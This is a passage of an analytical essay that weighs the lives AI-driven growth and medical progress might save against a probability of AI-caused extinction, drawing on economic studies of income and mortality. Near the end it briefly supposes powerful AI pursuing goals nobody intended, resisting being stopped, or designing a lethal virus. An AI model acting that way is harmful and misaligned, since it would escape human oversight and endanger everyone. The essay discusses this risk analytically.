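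This pattern had weakened by the 2000s but reappeared in the Great Recession of 2007–2009. In *Lives versus Livelihoods*, Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues (2025) divided the country into 741 local labour markets and compared the places where unemployment rose most with those where it rose least. For each additional percentage point of unemployment, an area's age-adjusted death rate fell by 0.5%. Unemployment rose by an average of 4.6 points, which implies a 2.3% fall in the death rate. Death rates stayed lower for at least ten years, although the estimates for the later years are much less precise.

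Of more than 300 experts whom Finkelstein and colleagues surveyed in 2023, half expected the recession to have raised mortality, and only 27% correctly expected a fall. The team calculated that a local shock of this size gave one in 25 people aged 55 an extra year of life, or about two weeks each when averaged over everyone of that age. The same gain per person would offset a 0.1% chance of extinction, but here it came from a recession rather than from economic growth.

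About three-quarters of the people whose deaths the recession averted were 65 or older. Few of them depended on a wage, so changes in their own work or income can't be the main reason fewer of them died. Cleaner air is a better explanation. When factories and lorries run less, the air contains fewer of the fine particles that damage hearts and lungs. Finkelstein and colleagues estimate that cleaner air accounts for at least 20% of the fall in deaths, and possibly all of it. They found little evidence for the other explanations they considered: more time for people out of work to look after themselves, less spread of infections, and better care in nursing homes.

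Comparing places can't detect effects that hit the whole country at once, which is an important limitation. The stock market crash, for example, could have harmed people in every state. US death rates fell more slowly after the recession than before it, and Finkelstein and colleagues can't say whether the recession contributed.

Economists also disagree about whether deeper recessions have the same effect. Finkelstein and colleagues cite a study of almost three dozen countries over 200 years, by Cutler, Huang and Lleras-Muney, which found that mortality fell in small recessions but rose in large ones. In *Health Effects of Economic Crises* (2016), Ruhm tentatively concluded that severe US recessions lowered mortality by about twice as much as the rise in unemployment alone would predict.

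These findings are compatible with the claim that growth lengthens lives over decades. A recession reduces what a country produces for a few years, and pollution falls at once, but the country keeps the sewers, hospitals and trained doctors that earlier growth paid for. In a long expansion, the extra pollution arrives early, while better housing and health care take years to build. Ruhm found some evidence that the harm from an upturn shrank or disappeared when the growth lasted. The long-run trend is also much larger than the effect of recessions. A fall of 2.3% is about what the United States had achieved every two years, on average, over the half-century before the Great Recession.

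A defender of growth can't dismiss these results entirely, though, because the lower death rates after 2007 lasted a decade. If pollution is the main reason, the harm from growth depends more on how a country produces its energy and goods than on how rich it becomes. A boom powered by coal would be worse for health than one powered by solar or nuclear energy.

### Layoffs and import competition

A recession can be far more dangerous for the people who lose their jobs. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) followed men in Pennsylvania who had worked for the same employer from 1974 to 1979. They counted a man as displaced if he left between 1980 and 1986 and his firm had lost at least 30% of its peak workforce. A cut that large has little to do with any one worker's health. They matched the employment records to deaths up to 2006.

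In the year after losing their jobs, these men died at rates 50–100% higher than expected. The gap narrowed over time, but after 20 years their annual risk of death was still 10–15% higher. If the gap never closed, a man who lost his job at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life. Losing a job close to retirement age had little long-term effect, perhaps because these men could soon claim a pension and public health insurance.

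Firms might lay off their least healthy workers, which would make layoffs look deadlier than they are. To test this, Sullivan and von Wachter also compared everyone at the shrinking firms, including those who kept their jobs, with workers elsewhere, and the results were consistent with their main finding. They also excluded men who died in the year of the layoff, since some of them would have kept their jobs had they lived. Excluding these deaths probably makes the estimated harm too small.

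Displaced men earned roughly 40% less than expected in the year after the layoff, and 15–20% less in the long run. Using the correlation between earnings and mortality in the same data, Sullivan and von Wachter calculated that the lasting loss of earnings could explain 50–75% of the lasting rise in deaths. This seems to fit the wealth channel, with lower income raising mortality, but the calculation treats the whole correlation as causal, which the Swedish lottery results give good reason to doubt. Job loss also causes stress, and in the United States it can mean losing health insurance.

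The damage may be smaller elsewhere. Pennsylvania had an unusually severe recession in the early 1980s, and Sullivan and von Wachter accept that their results may somewhat overstate the typical harm. They cite one study that found higher mortality for up to four years after Swedish firms closed, and another that found no such effect in Finland. *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* reports that when Dutch firms closed, older male employees became 0.60 percentage points more likely to die within five years, apparently because of stress and lifestyle changes.

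These findings are compatible with the fall in total deaths during recessions, because a recession can lower the overall death rate while raising it among people who lose their jobs. Those people suffer a large and lasting loss of earnings, but most workers keep their jobs and lose little of their lifetime income, and older people breathe cleaner air.

Trade and new technology can also destroy jobs while the rest of the economy grows. Pierce and Schott (2020), in *Trade Liberalization and Mortality*, studied what happened after October 2000, when the US Congress guaranteed permanently low tariffs on Chinese goods. The tariffs were already low, but the government had to renew them every year, and the risk of a sudden increase had discouraged firms from moving production to China. Pierce and Schott measured each county's exposure to the change based on its industries in 1990, then compared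 death certificates from 1990 to 2013 in counties with high and low exposure.

In a 2018 draft of the paper, Pierce and Schott compared a county at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th. The more exposed county had two to three additional overdose deaths a year per 100,000 people. That is a large effect, since the average county rate in 2000 was five. The increase occurred mainly among working-age white people. Overdose rates had not been rising faster in exposed counties before 2000, and the result held after Pierce and Schott accounted for differences in state opioid laws.

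The evidence on suicide is less consistent. An earlier draft by Pierce and Schott reported more suicides in exposed counties, but the 2018 version found little relationship between exposure and suicide. The earlier draft also reported fewer fatal heart attacks in those counties, which resembles the pattern in recessions. Import competition may therefore have changed what people died of without raising total deaths much, although the people who died of overdoses were probably much younger than those who avoided a fatal heart attack.

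Any estimate of the lives that growth saves should subtract deaths like these. If one worker in ten lost a job at 40 and, as in Pennsylvania, lost 1.25 years of life, the average loss across all workers would be about six and a half weeks, or nearly a third of the gain needed to offset a 1% chance of extinction. We don't know how many workers AI will displace, or whether they would fare as badly as steelworkers did in the 1980s. Governments could reduce the harm with better unemployment benefits and health insurance.

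The table lists the main results. The changes in income differ so much in kind that the effects are not directly comparable.

| Study | Setting | Change in income or jobs | Effect on mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker and colleagues | Poor households in rural Kenya | One-off $1,000, about 75% of yearly spending | Infant deaths 48% lower during the programme |
| Cesarini and colleagues | Swedish lottery players | Most of the money in prizes of $20,000 to $800,000 | No detectable effect |
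| Snyder and Evans | US pensioners born around 1917 | Sharply higher pensions for those born earlier | Higher death rate in the higher-income group |
| Finkelstein and colleagues | US local areas in the Great Recession | Unemployment up 4.6 percentage points | Death rate 2.3% lower |
| Sullivan and von Wachter | Pennsylvanian men after mass layoffs | Earnings 15–20% lower in the long run | Death rate 50–100% higher at first, 10–15% higher after 20 years |
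| Pierce and Schott | US counties facing Chinese imports | Exposure at the 75th percentile instead of the 25th | 2–3 more overdose deaths a year per 100,000 people |

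## Estimates of how much income prevents one death

To weigh growth against a catastrophe, we need to know how much extra income it takes to prevent one death. Most published estimates come from critics of US regulation, who suspected that expensive safety rules kill people by making them poorer. Their method, health-health analysis, compares the lives a rule saves with the lives lost because people have less money to protect themselves. It covers only the effect of wealth on deaths.

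The method depends on a threshold, the income loss that causes one expected death. If the threshold is $100 million, a rule that costs $1 billion causes ten expected deaths, so it must prevent more than ten to save lives overall. One can also divide a gain in income by the threshold to estimate how many deaths the gain would prevent.

### From a slogan to a number

The idea began with the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. In *Richer is Safer*, Wildavsky (1980) observed that between 1870 and 1970 nearly every increase in wealth came with an increase in safety from accidents and disease, and asked why the US government was now giving up wealth to remove risks. In a second article with the same title, Wildavsky (1981) argued that such policies make particular groups safer at the expense of society as a whole.

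In *Mortality Risks Induced by Economic Expenditures* (1990), the decision scientist Ralph Keeney estimated how many people would die if the cost of a rule reduced family incomes. He started from the correlation between income and death rates and assumed that low income causes the extra deaths. He calculated one death for every $3.14 million to $7.25 million in costs (in 1980 dollars), depending on which families paid. According to Reason's *Regulation* (1992), Keeney stressed that this threshold was "for illustrative purposes only".

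In 1992 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal rules, used the estimate anyway to assess new limits on air contaminants in workplaces. The safety agency OSHA expected the limits to cost $163 million and prevent 8 to 13 deaths a year. OMB divided the cost by the estimated $7.5 million per death, concluded that the rule would cause 22 deaths, and suspended its review.

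GAO, Congress's auditor, criticized this calculation in *Risk-Risk Analysis* (1992). It objected that Keeney had assumed causation without showing it, and that his own curve was nearly flat for men who earned more than $20,000. Even if construction workers bore their industry's whole share of the cost, each would lose only $29 a year. OMB had also ignored the 31,000 illnesses a year that OSHA expected the rule to prevent. Keeney told GAO that OMB had misapplied his model, though he agreed with the spirit of what it was doing.

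The $29 objection is weaker than it sounds. A loss that small won't visibly harm any one worker, but if it raises each worker's risk of death very slightly, it can still cause deaths among five million workers. The objection about causation is more serious, and later versions of the method tried to avoid it.

### The indirect formula

In *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria* (1994), the economist Kip Viscusi derived the threshold from how people spend their own money, without using the correlation between income and death rates. If people buy health care and safety until the next purchase is no longer worth its price to them, preventing one more expected death costs the value of a statistical life (VSL). An extra dollar of health spending therefore prevents 1/VSL deaths.

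People spend only part of any extra income on health. If that share is *s*, an extra dollar of income prevents *s*/VSL deaths, and turning this upside down gives the threshold:

income loss that causes one death = VSL ÷ *s*

For example, suppose the VSL is $10 million and people spend a tenth of extra income on health. If they lose $100 million of income between them, they cut their health spending by $10 million, enough to have saved one life. They would have spent the other $90 million on things that don't affect survival.

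Viscusi concluded that rules costing more than $30 million to $70 million per life saved do more harm than good. In *Death by Regulation*, Broughel and Viscusi (2017) updated the calculation with a VSL of $9.4 million. They estimated that health care takes up between 10.9% and 17.8% of income. The lower figure is based on household spending and employers' insurance payments, and the higher one on total national spending. They also assumed that a 10% rise in income raises health spending by 7%, so the share of each extra dollar that goes to health is 0.7 times the average share, or between 7.6 and 12.5 cents. Dividing $9.4 million by these shares gives $75.4 million to $123.2 million, with a midpoint of $99.3 million. In *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (2021), they raised the midpoint to $108.5 million for 2019.

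These figures are several times higher than those from Keeney's approach, which range from about $8 million to $26 million for the United States in 2015 dollars. Broughel and Viscusi think the older figures are too low because some people are poor because they are ill. They also point out that a threshold close to the value of a statistical life makes little sense. If losing $10 million of income killed one person, spending $10 million to save someone would save no lives on net, yet people regularly pay for safety at about that rate.

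The higher threshold makes the test easy for most regulations to pass. Broughel and Viscusi looked at nine air-pollution rules with average costs of $200,000 to $24 million per life saved. All nine passed, though the estimates of lives saved are very uncertain. A rule at the top of that range would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test because it costs more per life saved than the value of a statistical life (VSL).

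### How far to trust the formula

The formula replaces one causal assumption with another, that the last $9.4 million spent on health care prevents one death. That figure, the value of a statistical life (VSL), comes mostly from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. If people overestimate what medicine does for them, or buy it mainly for comfort and reassurance, the true threshold is higher. But the formula leaves out food, housing and safer cars, which also protect people, and this makes the threshold too high.

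Some ways of spending money shorten life. Broughel and Viscusi cite studies in which extra income led Americans to smoke more and women to gain weight, and others in which drug deaths rose around the days benefits arrived. They left these effects out of their formula because the evidence was too mixed. Viscusi and two colleagues had included such behaviour in a 1999 estimate, which came to only $15 million of income per death prevented, in 1990 dollars. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which habits an economist includes, and the width of the published range doesn't reflect that.

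Broughel and Viscusi accept that many studies find no effect of income on mortality, but reply that most of those studies cover only a few years or only adults, while money may have most of its effect in childhood. They also cite research on casinos opened by Native American tribes, which found that deaths in the surrounding county fell by 2% after four or more years. If they are right about childhood, the threshold could be roughly correct for society as a whole and still overstate how much growth would help adults who are already alive.

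The Swedish lottery study found no effect, but that doesn't refute the formula. At $99.3 million per death, prizes totaling almost $1 billion should have prevented about ten deaths, probably too few to detect among so many players. The result is much harder to reconcile with the lowest of the older estimates, under which the prizes should have prevented more than a hundred deaths.

### Broughel's case against AI rules

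In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Important question*, James Broughel used the method to consider how many people new AI regulations would kill, with a threshold of $75 million. He was responding to a draft White House memo that would require federal agencies to assess the risks of their AI systems. He argued that many AI rules cost money but are not designed to save lives, so they can only raise mortality.

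Broughel gives the example of a rule that costs $1 billion today and saves 50 people in five years. At $75 million per death, the cost leads to about 13 deaths, so the rule raises mortality at first and lowers it once the 50 people are saved. But Broughel assumes that businesses would have invested $750 million of the $1 billion at a return of 7% a year, while the $75 million threshold rises by only 2% a year as people get richer. The lost income therefore leads to more and more deaths. He says that after about ten years these deaths cancel out the 50 lives saved, and the rule raises mortality from then on.

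His numbers don't produce that result. After ten years, $750 million growing at 7% becomes about $1.48 billion. The $250 million that people would have spent straight away brings the total to about $1.73 billion. Dividing that by a threshold that has risen to $91 million gives about 19 deaths. The number of deaths reaches 50 only after about 33 years.

Even the slower reversal happens only if every dollar of profit is reinvested. At 7%, that would turn the original $750 million into about $650 billion after a century. In practice, people spend much of what their investments earn, and that money stops compounding. Broughel also leaves out what the 50 people saved by the rule would contribute by working, saving and investing.

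The result also depends on discounting. If an analyst discounted later deaths at the same 7% rate at which the investment grows, the growth would cancel out, and the rule's discounted death toll would never exceed the original 13. Broughel (2020) argues in *The Value of a Statistical Life is Not Efficient* that this misuses discounting. He thinks economists should count the lost returns directly, and that the VSL misleads them by treating investment that would have grown as ordinary consumption. His objection is reasonable for deaths, since it is hard to explain why a death in 2060 should matter much less than one today, but it doesn't justify assuming a century of uninterrupted reinvestment.

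Viscusi, who estimated the threshold with Broughel, rejects Broughel's wider criticism of the VSL. In *Failing to Think Properly About the Value of a Statistical Life* (2020), he defends it as a measure of what the people affected by a policy would pay for their own safety. He doesn't address the argument about compounding.

Compounding would be an awkward argument for faster AI, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would also end all returns on investment. Anyone who counts a century of returns lost to a delay also has to count the returns lost to extinction. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots*, Broughel writes that existential risks deserve careful evaluation, and priority if they prove large enough.

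### Who pays, and what gets counted twice

Money spent complying with a rule usually becomes someone else's income. When a factory has to install filters, for example, the people who make and fit them earn more. In *On the Relevance of Risk-Risk Analysis to Policy Evaluation*, a draft report for the US Environmental Protection Agency, Frank Arnold (1995) points out that a rule could take a trivial amount from many consumers and raise the incomes of a few poor workers. Its effect on incomes might then save lives, rather than cause deaths as risk-risk analysis assumes. Arnold agreed with the method's supporters that many regulations were too expensive, but he thought tracing all these income changes would be impractical.

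The effect also depends on who loses the money. Arnold gives the example of a cost of $1 million a year, which probably wouldn't harm anyone's health if a million consumers shared it, but might if it fell on 1,000 workers. A small group of wealthy shareholders could bear it without any effect on their health. Broughel and Viscusi reply that a later study by Keeney found little difference between concentrating a cost on one industry and spreading it across society. But they accept that a smaller loss is enough to cause one death among poor people, and they cite an estimate that the amount is about half as high for the poorest fifth of Americans as for the richest fifth.

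Likewise, if most of the income from AI-driven growth goes to people who are already rich, that growth will prevent fewer deaths than an average threshold implies.

Arnold also objects that when someone becomes poorer, adding their higher risk of death to their lost income counts part of the loss twice. The person might buy less medical care, take fewer holidays and move to a smaller home. The total value of these losses to them is the income they lost. Similarly, an argument for faster AI can count the full value of people's extra income or the lives that income saves, but it shouldn't add the two together.

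Producing more goods also kills and injures workers. In *The Fatality and Injury Costs of Expenditures*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (1994) estimated that this harm generally amounts to 3–4% of the cost of an industry's output. Injuries and illnesses account for more of it than deaths. They wanted regulators to count this harm against safety rules, but growth causes it too, at least until machines do the dangerous work.

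### Offsetting a 1% risk of extinction

Wildavsky extended his argument to unlikely disasters in his book *Searching for Safety*. According to a Cato Institute review, he held that richer societies are safer, and that societies can't easily separate the risky parts of economic activity from the parts that make them richer. One can use the threshold to check how much richer a society would have to become.

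A 1% chance of extinction means 3.4 million expected deaths among 340 million Americans. At $99.3 million of extra income per death prevented, preventing that many deaths would take about $338 trillion. This is more than eleven years of US GDP, which is about $29 trillion a year (around $85,000 per person). If AI made GDP permanently 10% higher, the extra income would prevent about 29,000 deaths a year and take 117 years to offset the risk.

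The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds.

| Threshold | Income needed to offset a 1% risk | Years of US GDP | Years needed if GDP is 10% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million (lowest US estimate from Keeney's approach) | $27 trillion | 0.9 | 9 |
| $26 million (highest US estimate from that approach) | $88 trillion | 3 | 31 |
| $75.4 million (low end, Broughel and Viscusi) | $256 trillion | 9 | 89 |
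| $99.3 million (midpoint) | $338 trillion | 12 | 117 |
| $123.2 million (high end) | $419 trillion | 14 | 145 |

The thresholds are in 2015 dollars and the GDP figure is more recent, so inflation makes all these periods look shorter than they are. Economic growth over such a long time would increase the value of a 10% gain, but the VSL would also rise, making each death more expensive to prevent.

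Counting lives in this way sets a much higher bar for growth than asking what people would accept. Jones values avoiding a 1% risk of death at about $100,000 a person, whereas the health-health calculation requires nearly $1 million a person to offset the same risk. The figures differ because people care about more than survival. Someone might consider $100,000 fair compensation for the risk, even though they would spend only about $10,000 of it on staying alive. An advocate of faster AI can reasonably count all the benefits of wealth, but would then be arguing that the money is worth the deaths, not that growth saves more people than AI kills.

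### Where the straight line breaks

Broughel and Viscusi designed the threshold for small changes in income, and it gives absurd results for large ones. It implies that if Americans lost their entire income for a year, only about 290,000 would die. It also implies that a tenfold increase in GDP would prevent 2.6 million of the roughly 3 million deaths that occur each year.

A better calculation raises the threshold, the income needed to prevent one death, as people get richer. If it rises in proportion to income, the tenfold increase would prevent about 670,000 deaths a year and offset a 1% risk in five years. A 10% gain would take 117 years, so the result depends heavily on the size of the boom. The calculation still assumes that extra income would keep preventing deaths at a predictable rate, even at incomes far beyond any that economists have studied. Among rich Americans, a nearly ninefold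 difference in income is associated with less than one extra year of life, and some of that difference has other causes.

Another problem with the slower scenarios is that almost everyone now alive would die anyway over 117 years, so a 10% gain would mostly save people born later. The catastrophe would kill people who are alive when it happens. If only the present population counts, a permanent 10% gain would therefore never make up for the risk.

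The wait is even longer if we count years of life instead of deaths. Broughel and Viscusi note that an analyst can divide the threshold by the number of years at stake. If each death that income prevents adds ten years of life, and the average person would lose 40 years in an extinction, the wait grows from 117 years to almost 470.

A country could shorten these periods considerably by spending some of its extra income on saving lives. Broughel and Viscusi cite an estimate that several US states saved lives at a cost of $327,000 to $867,000 per life when they expanded Medicaid, public insurance for people with low incomes. That is less than a hundredth of the rise in income that would prevent one death by itself. If the government spent 1% of the gains from growth on equally effective programmes, that 1% would save about as many lives as the other 99%. However, the government would eventually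 run out of uninsured people to cover, and it could pay for much of this without AI.

### Lower prices in poor countries

Preventing a death takes far less extra income in a poor country than in a rich one. Broughel and Viscusi cite an estimate that outside the United States, the value of a statistical life (VSL) rises by about 1.1% for each 1% rise in income. For a country with an average income of $1,000, this implies a VSL of about $71,000. If people there spend a tenth of any extra income on health, preventing one death would take $710,000 in extra income, less than a hundredth of the US figure.

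But incomes there are also much lower. To offset a 1% risk of death, each person in that country would need about $7,100, or seven years' income, compared with nearly twelve years' income for an American. The same percentage growth therefore offsets more of the risk in the poor country, though the advantage is far less than a hundredfold.

The cash grants in Kenya allow a rough check of the formula against real deaths. The charity gave away about $10 million, and eligible families had 6,347 babies during the programme. If half of those babies were born in villages that received the money, the grants prevented about 60 infant deaths, or one for every $160,000 or so. A 1% risk of death for everyone in a household of five is 0.05 expected deaths. Offsetting that would take about $8,000, or six years of the household's spending. This is close to the formula's answer, but that may be a coincidence,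 since the trial measured only the deaths of young children.

Targeted health care costs even less per life saved. Charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell save a life for roughly $5,000. A 1% chance of extinction amounts to 83 million expected deaths worldwide, and preventing that many deaths at $5,000 each would cost about $415 billion, less than 2% of one year's US GDP. In practice it would cost more, because the $5,000 figure applies only while there are still children without malaria nets or basic vaccines. But rich countries can already afford to reach those children, so making rich countries richer wouldn't necessarily save them.

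## Forecasts of growth, medical progress and catastrophe

The time growth would take to offset a risk of extinction depends heavily on the size of the boom, so any comparison requires a growth forecast. It also requires a forecast of medical progress and a probability of catastrophe. Economists can debate growth using two centuries of data, and a few dozen AI-discovered drugs have been through at least one clinical trial, but there is no comparable record for estimating the risk of extinction.

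### How fast the economy might grow

Many people who build AI expect economic growth far outside historical experience. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* raises the possibility of 30% or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s. By comparison, the US economy grew by about 2.4% a year between 2021 and 2025.

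In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas dispute all these forecasts. They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that the uncertainty is enormous. They have also bet that US output per head will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI's abilities has already begun, and they accept that output could also explode under standard growth theory. Normally, each additional machine adds less output than the last because there are only so many workers to operate them, but that limit disappears if machines can replace the workers.

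They doubt that five conditions will all hold at once:

- Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy.
- People have to keep spending heavily on the things that machines make, instead of on personal care, land and other things that machines can't easily supply.
- Someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest in producing it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain.
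- AI has to automate research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

The second condition is easy to underestimate. If AI made legal advice almost free, people would spend the savings on something else, perhaps housing or nursing care. Growth would then depend on how quickly builders and nurses could produce more. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such bottlenecks weak links. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports their estimates that output would be only 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

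Other researchers think the bottlenecks will not prevent much faster growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found none decisive. They concluded that AI able to replace human labour broadly could plausibly make growth ten times faster. In a simulation by the research group Epoch AI, growth passed 30% a year once AI had automated roughly 50–70% of tasks. Even with much tighter bottlenecks, growth usually still accelerated greatly. But the simulated boom came within five years, which Epoch AI called far too soon to be plausible, so the model is better evidence that a boom is possible than of when it might come.

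At the other extreme, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, the part of growth that doesn't come from using more workers or machines. He judged that most of the tasks exposed to AI were worth little or were not yet reliably automatable. The second judgement has become less accurate since then. In July 2026 Acemoglu publicly supported Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, who warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. In his comment, he called for redirecting AI to benefit workers but gave no new growth figure.

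Growth data do not yet show which forecasts are right. Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) calculates that AI spending added 0.4 percentage points to US output in 2025. This is almost six times Acemoglu's figure, but the two measure different things, because building a data centre adds to output even if the AI inside it never makes anyone more productive.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) to predict US economic growth. The median forecast in each group was 2.5% a year for the late 2020s. If AI surpassed humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% in the late 2040s, and the median AI expert expected 5.3%. Most of the disagreement was about how such AI would affect the economy,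 so further technical breakthroughs may not bring the forecasts much closer together.

Only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, which took eight hours on average, so the respondents may be unusual. The survey closed in February 2026, before most of that year's advances.

The table shows how much higher income would be after 15 years at each of these growth rates than at 2%. The last column shows how long that extra income would then have to last to offset a 1% risk of extinction, if the income needed to prevent one death starts at Broughel and Viscusi's midpoint of $99.3 million and rises in proportion to income.

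| Growth per year | Income after 15 years, compared with 2% growth | Further years needed to offset a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 8% higher | 159 |
| 4.5% | 44% higher | 32 |
| 10% | 3.1 times as high | 10 |
| 30% | 38 times as high | 3 |

Moll and Imas's baseline would be a historic boom, but the wait would still last decades. The last two rows apply the threshold far beyond the evidence for it. No row subtracts deaths among workers who lose their jobs, which faster automation could increase.

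### What AI has done for medicine

As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The candidate closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. In two large trials, about 70% of patients who took it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% of those who took a placebo. The FDA should decide whether to approve it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

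Zasocitinib is weak evidence that AI will save lives, because it treats psoriasis, which is rarely fatal. Whether it counts as an AI drug is also disputed. The company that discovered it combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and the company's head of research rejects the label "AI drug" for a compound identified in 2020.

Rentosertib, a drug for the deadly lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a better test. Its developers used generative AI to choose both the molecule and the protein it blocks. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had started the much larger phase 3 trial, the last stage before a company applies for approval. The main results are due in October 2029.

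AI-discovered drugs have done better than usual in early trials but not in later ones. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports an analysis in which 21 of 24 such drugs succeeded in phase 1, which mainly tests safety, but only 4 of 10 succeeded in phase 2, which tests whether a drug works in patients. The usual success rates are about 50% in phase 1 and 40% in phase 2. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation, which is that AI is good at designing molecules with drug-like properties but has not yet become better at predicting whether blocking a particular protein will help a patient.

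These samples are too small to support much confidence, since four successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 74%. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that many of the results come from the companies' own disclosures. Some of the early success may also reflect easier problems. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports critics' point that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely.

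If the pattern is real, its effect is useful but limited. Raising phase 1 success from 50% to 87%, with no change in later phases, would yield about 1.7 times as many approved drugs from the same number of candidates. Cheaper discovery would also let companies test more candidates, but according to ProMarket, trials, including those of drugs that fail, account for most of the roughly $2.6 billion cost of a new drug.

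Some AI drug candidates have also failed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes a treatment for the nerve disease ALS that got no further than an early trial. Fortune (2025) reported that Recursion, one of the best-known AI drug companies, had shelved three candidates to cut costs after a merger. Most conventional drug candidates fail as well, so these cases are weak evidence against the technology, but they give no sign that AI candidates succeed more often.

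### A century of progress in a decade

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that powerful AI will let biology advance as much in five to ten years as it otherwise would have in 50 to 100. Those five to ten years begin only once powerful AI exists, and he doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year. According to McCarty's summary in *Levers for Biological Progress*, Amodei imagines preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers.

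US progress against heart disease and strokes added at most a little over three years of life in four decades. If that pace is a rough guide, the 50 to 100 years of progress that Amodei predicts would add about four to eight years, close to the 4.4 years that each survivor needs to offset a 10% chance of extinction. But younger people would have received part of that gain anyway, only later. The progress would have to include treatments for ageing itself, or something equally powerful, to offset much larger risks.

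The obstacle is how long clinical trials take. Phase 2 can last up to two years and phase 3 up to four. For cancer drugs, the three phases take almost 11 years on average, and fewer than 5% of candidates pass all three. In an interview, Amodei speculated that trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier to progress.

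Amodei's argument holds for trials that need many patients to detect a small benefit, because a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many. But a better design can't speed up a trial when the outcome itself is slow to appear. To show that a drug keeps healthy 60-year-olds alive longer, researchers have to follow them for years, unless they can find an early sign of ageing that reliably predicts death.

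Approval doesn't guarantee that patients get the drug, either. Many people still die of diarrhoea, although it is treatable. A drug that AI discovers in 2027 is therefore unlikely to have much effect on the world's death rate before the mid-2030s, unless governments change how they test and distribute medicines.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

The most widely quoted probabilities come from a 2023 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Jones reports that the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and that the means were above 10%. A minority of researchers gave very large estimates, which raised the means.

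One group of researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Another group gave a median of 10% that this would happen because humans couldn't control AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. No researcher had to contradict themselves, but well-founded estimates would not depend so much on a question's wording. Both questions included outcomes in which people survive without power, so multiplying these percentages by the world's population overstates expected deaths.

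Superforecasters have given much lower numbers. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, their median probability of AI causing extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% among AI experts. Months of debate barely narrowed the gap. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within a year or two, so their record is weak evidence of their skill at forecasts that run to 2100. AI researchers know more about the technology, but that doesn't make them good at predicting how governments, companies and criminals will use it. Both exercises also predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

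The main weakness of all these numbers is that nobody can check them. A weather forecaster can learn over hundreds of days whether it rains on about 10% of the days given a 10% chance, but someone forecasting extinction gets no feedback until it is too late. This doesn't justify treating the risk as zero, because Barnett's belief that the probability is very low can't be checked against a record either.

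The surveys also asked about the total risk, not the part of it that a delay would remove, which is harder still to estimate.

### The same AI brings the benefit and the danger

The estimates for growth, medical progress and catastrophe should be chosen together, because all three depend on how capable AI becomes. Growth of 10–30% a year would require AI that can do most human work, including research, with little supervision. An AI with those abilities would also be the hardest to stop if it pursued goals that nobody intended, and the most useful to someone planning an attack. Jones hopes that huge numbers of AI scientists might cure cancer, but he warns that a data centre full of Nobel-calibre biochemists could also invent a virus ten times deadlier than smallpox. An AI that only drafts letters and summarises documents is very unlikely to kill everyone, and it also won't double the economy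 every few years.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that limited AI would add half a year to each survivor's life and carry a 0.1% chance of extinction, while powerful AI would add eight years and carry a 20% chance. Extinction would take 40 years from each person. For powerful AI, the expected gain is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 years and the expected loss is 0.2 × 40 = 8 years, so people would lose 1.6 years on average. Someone who combined the benefits of powerful AI with the risk of limited AI would instead expect a gain of almost eight years.

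The right method is to calculate the result for each case separately, then weight the results by how likely each case is. Averaging the risk first is still misleading. If powerful AI has a one-in-five chance of arriving, the average probability of extinction is about 4%. Combining that with the eight-year benefit gives a gain of about six years, even though powerful AI would shorten lives.

Comparing a 10% chance of catastrophe with Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points of growth would make the opposite mistake and exaggerate the danger. Researchers who give a 10% chance are usually imagining AI far more capable than humans, while Acemoglu's figure is for a different technology.

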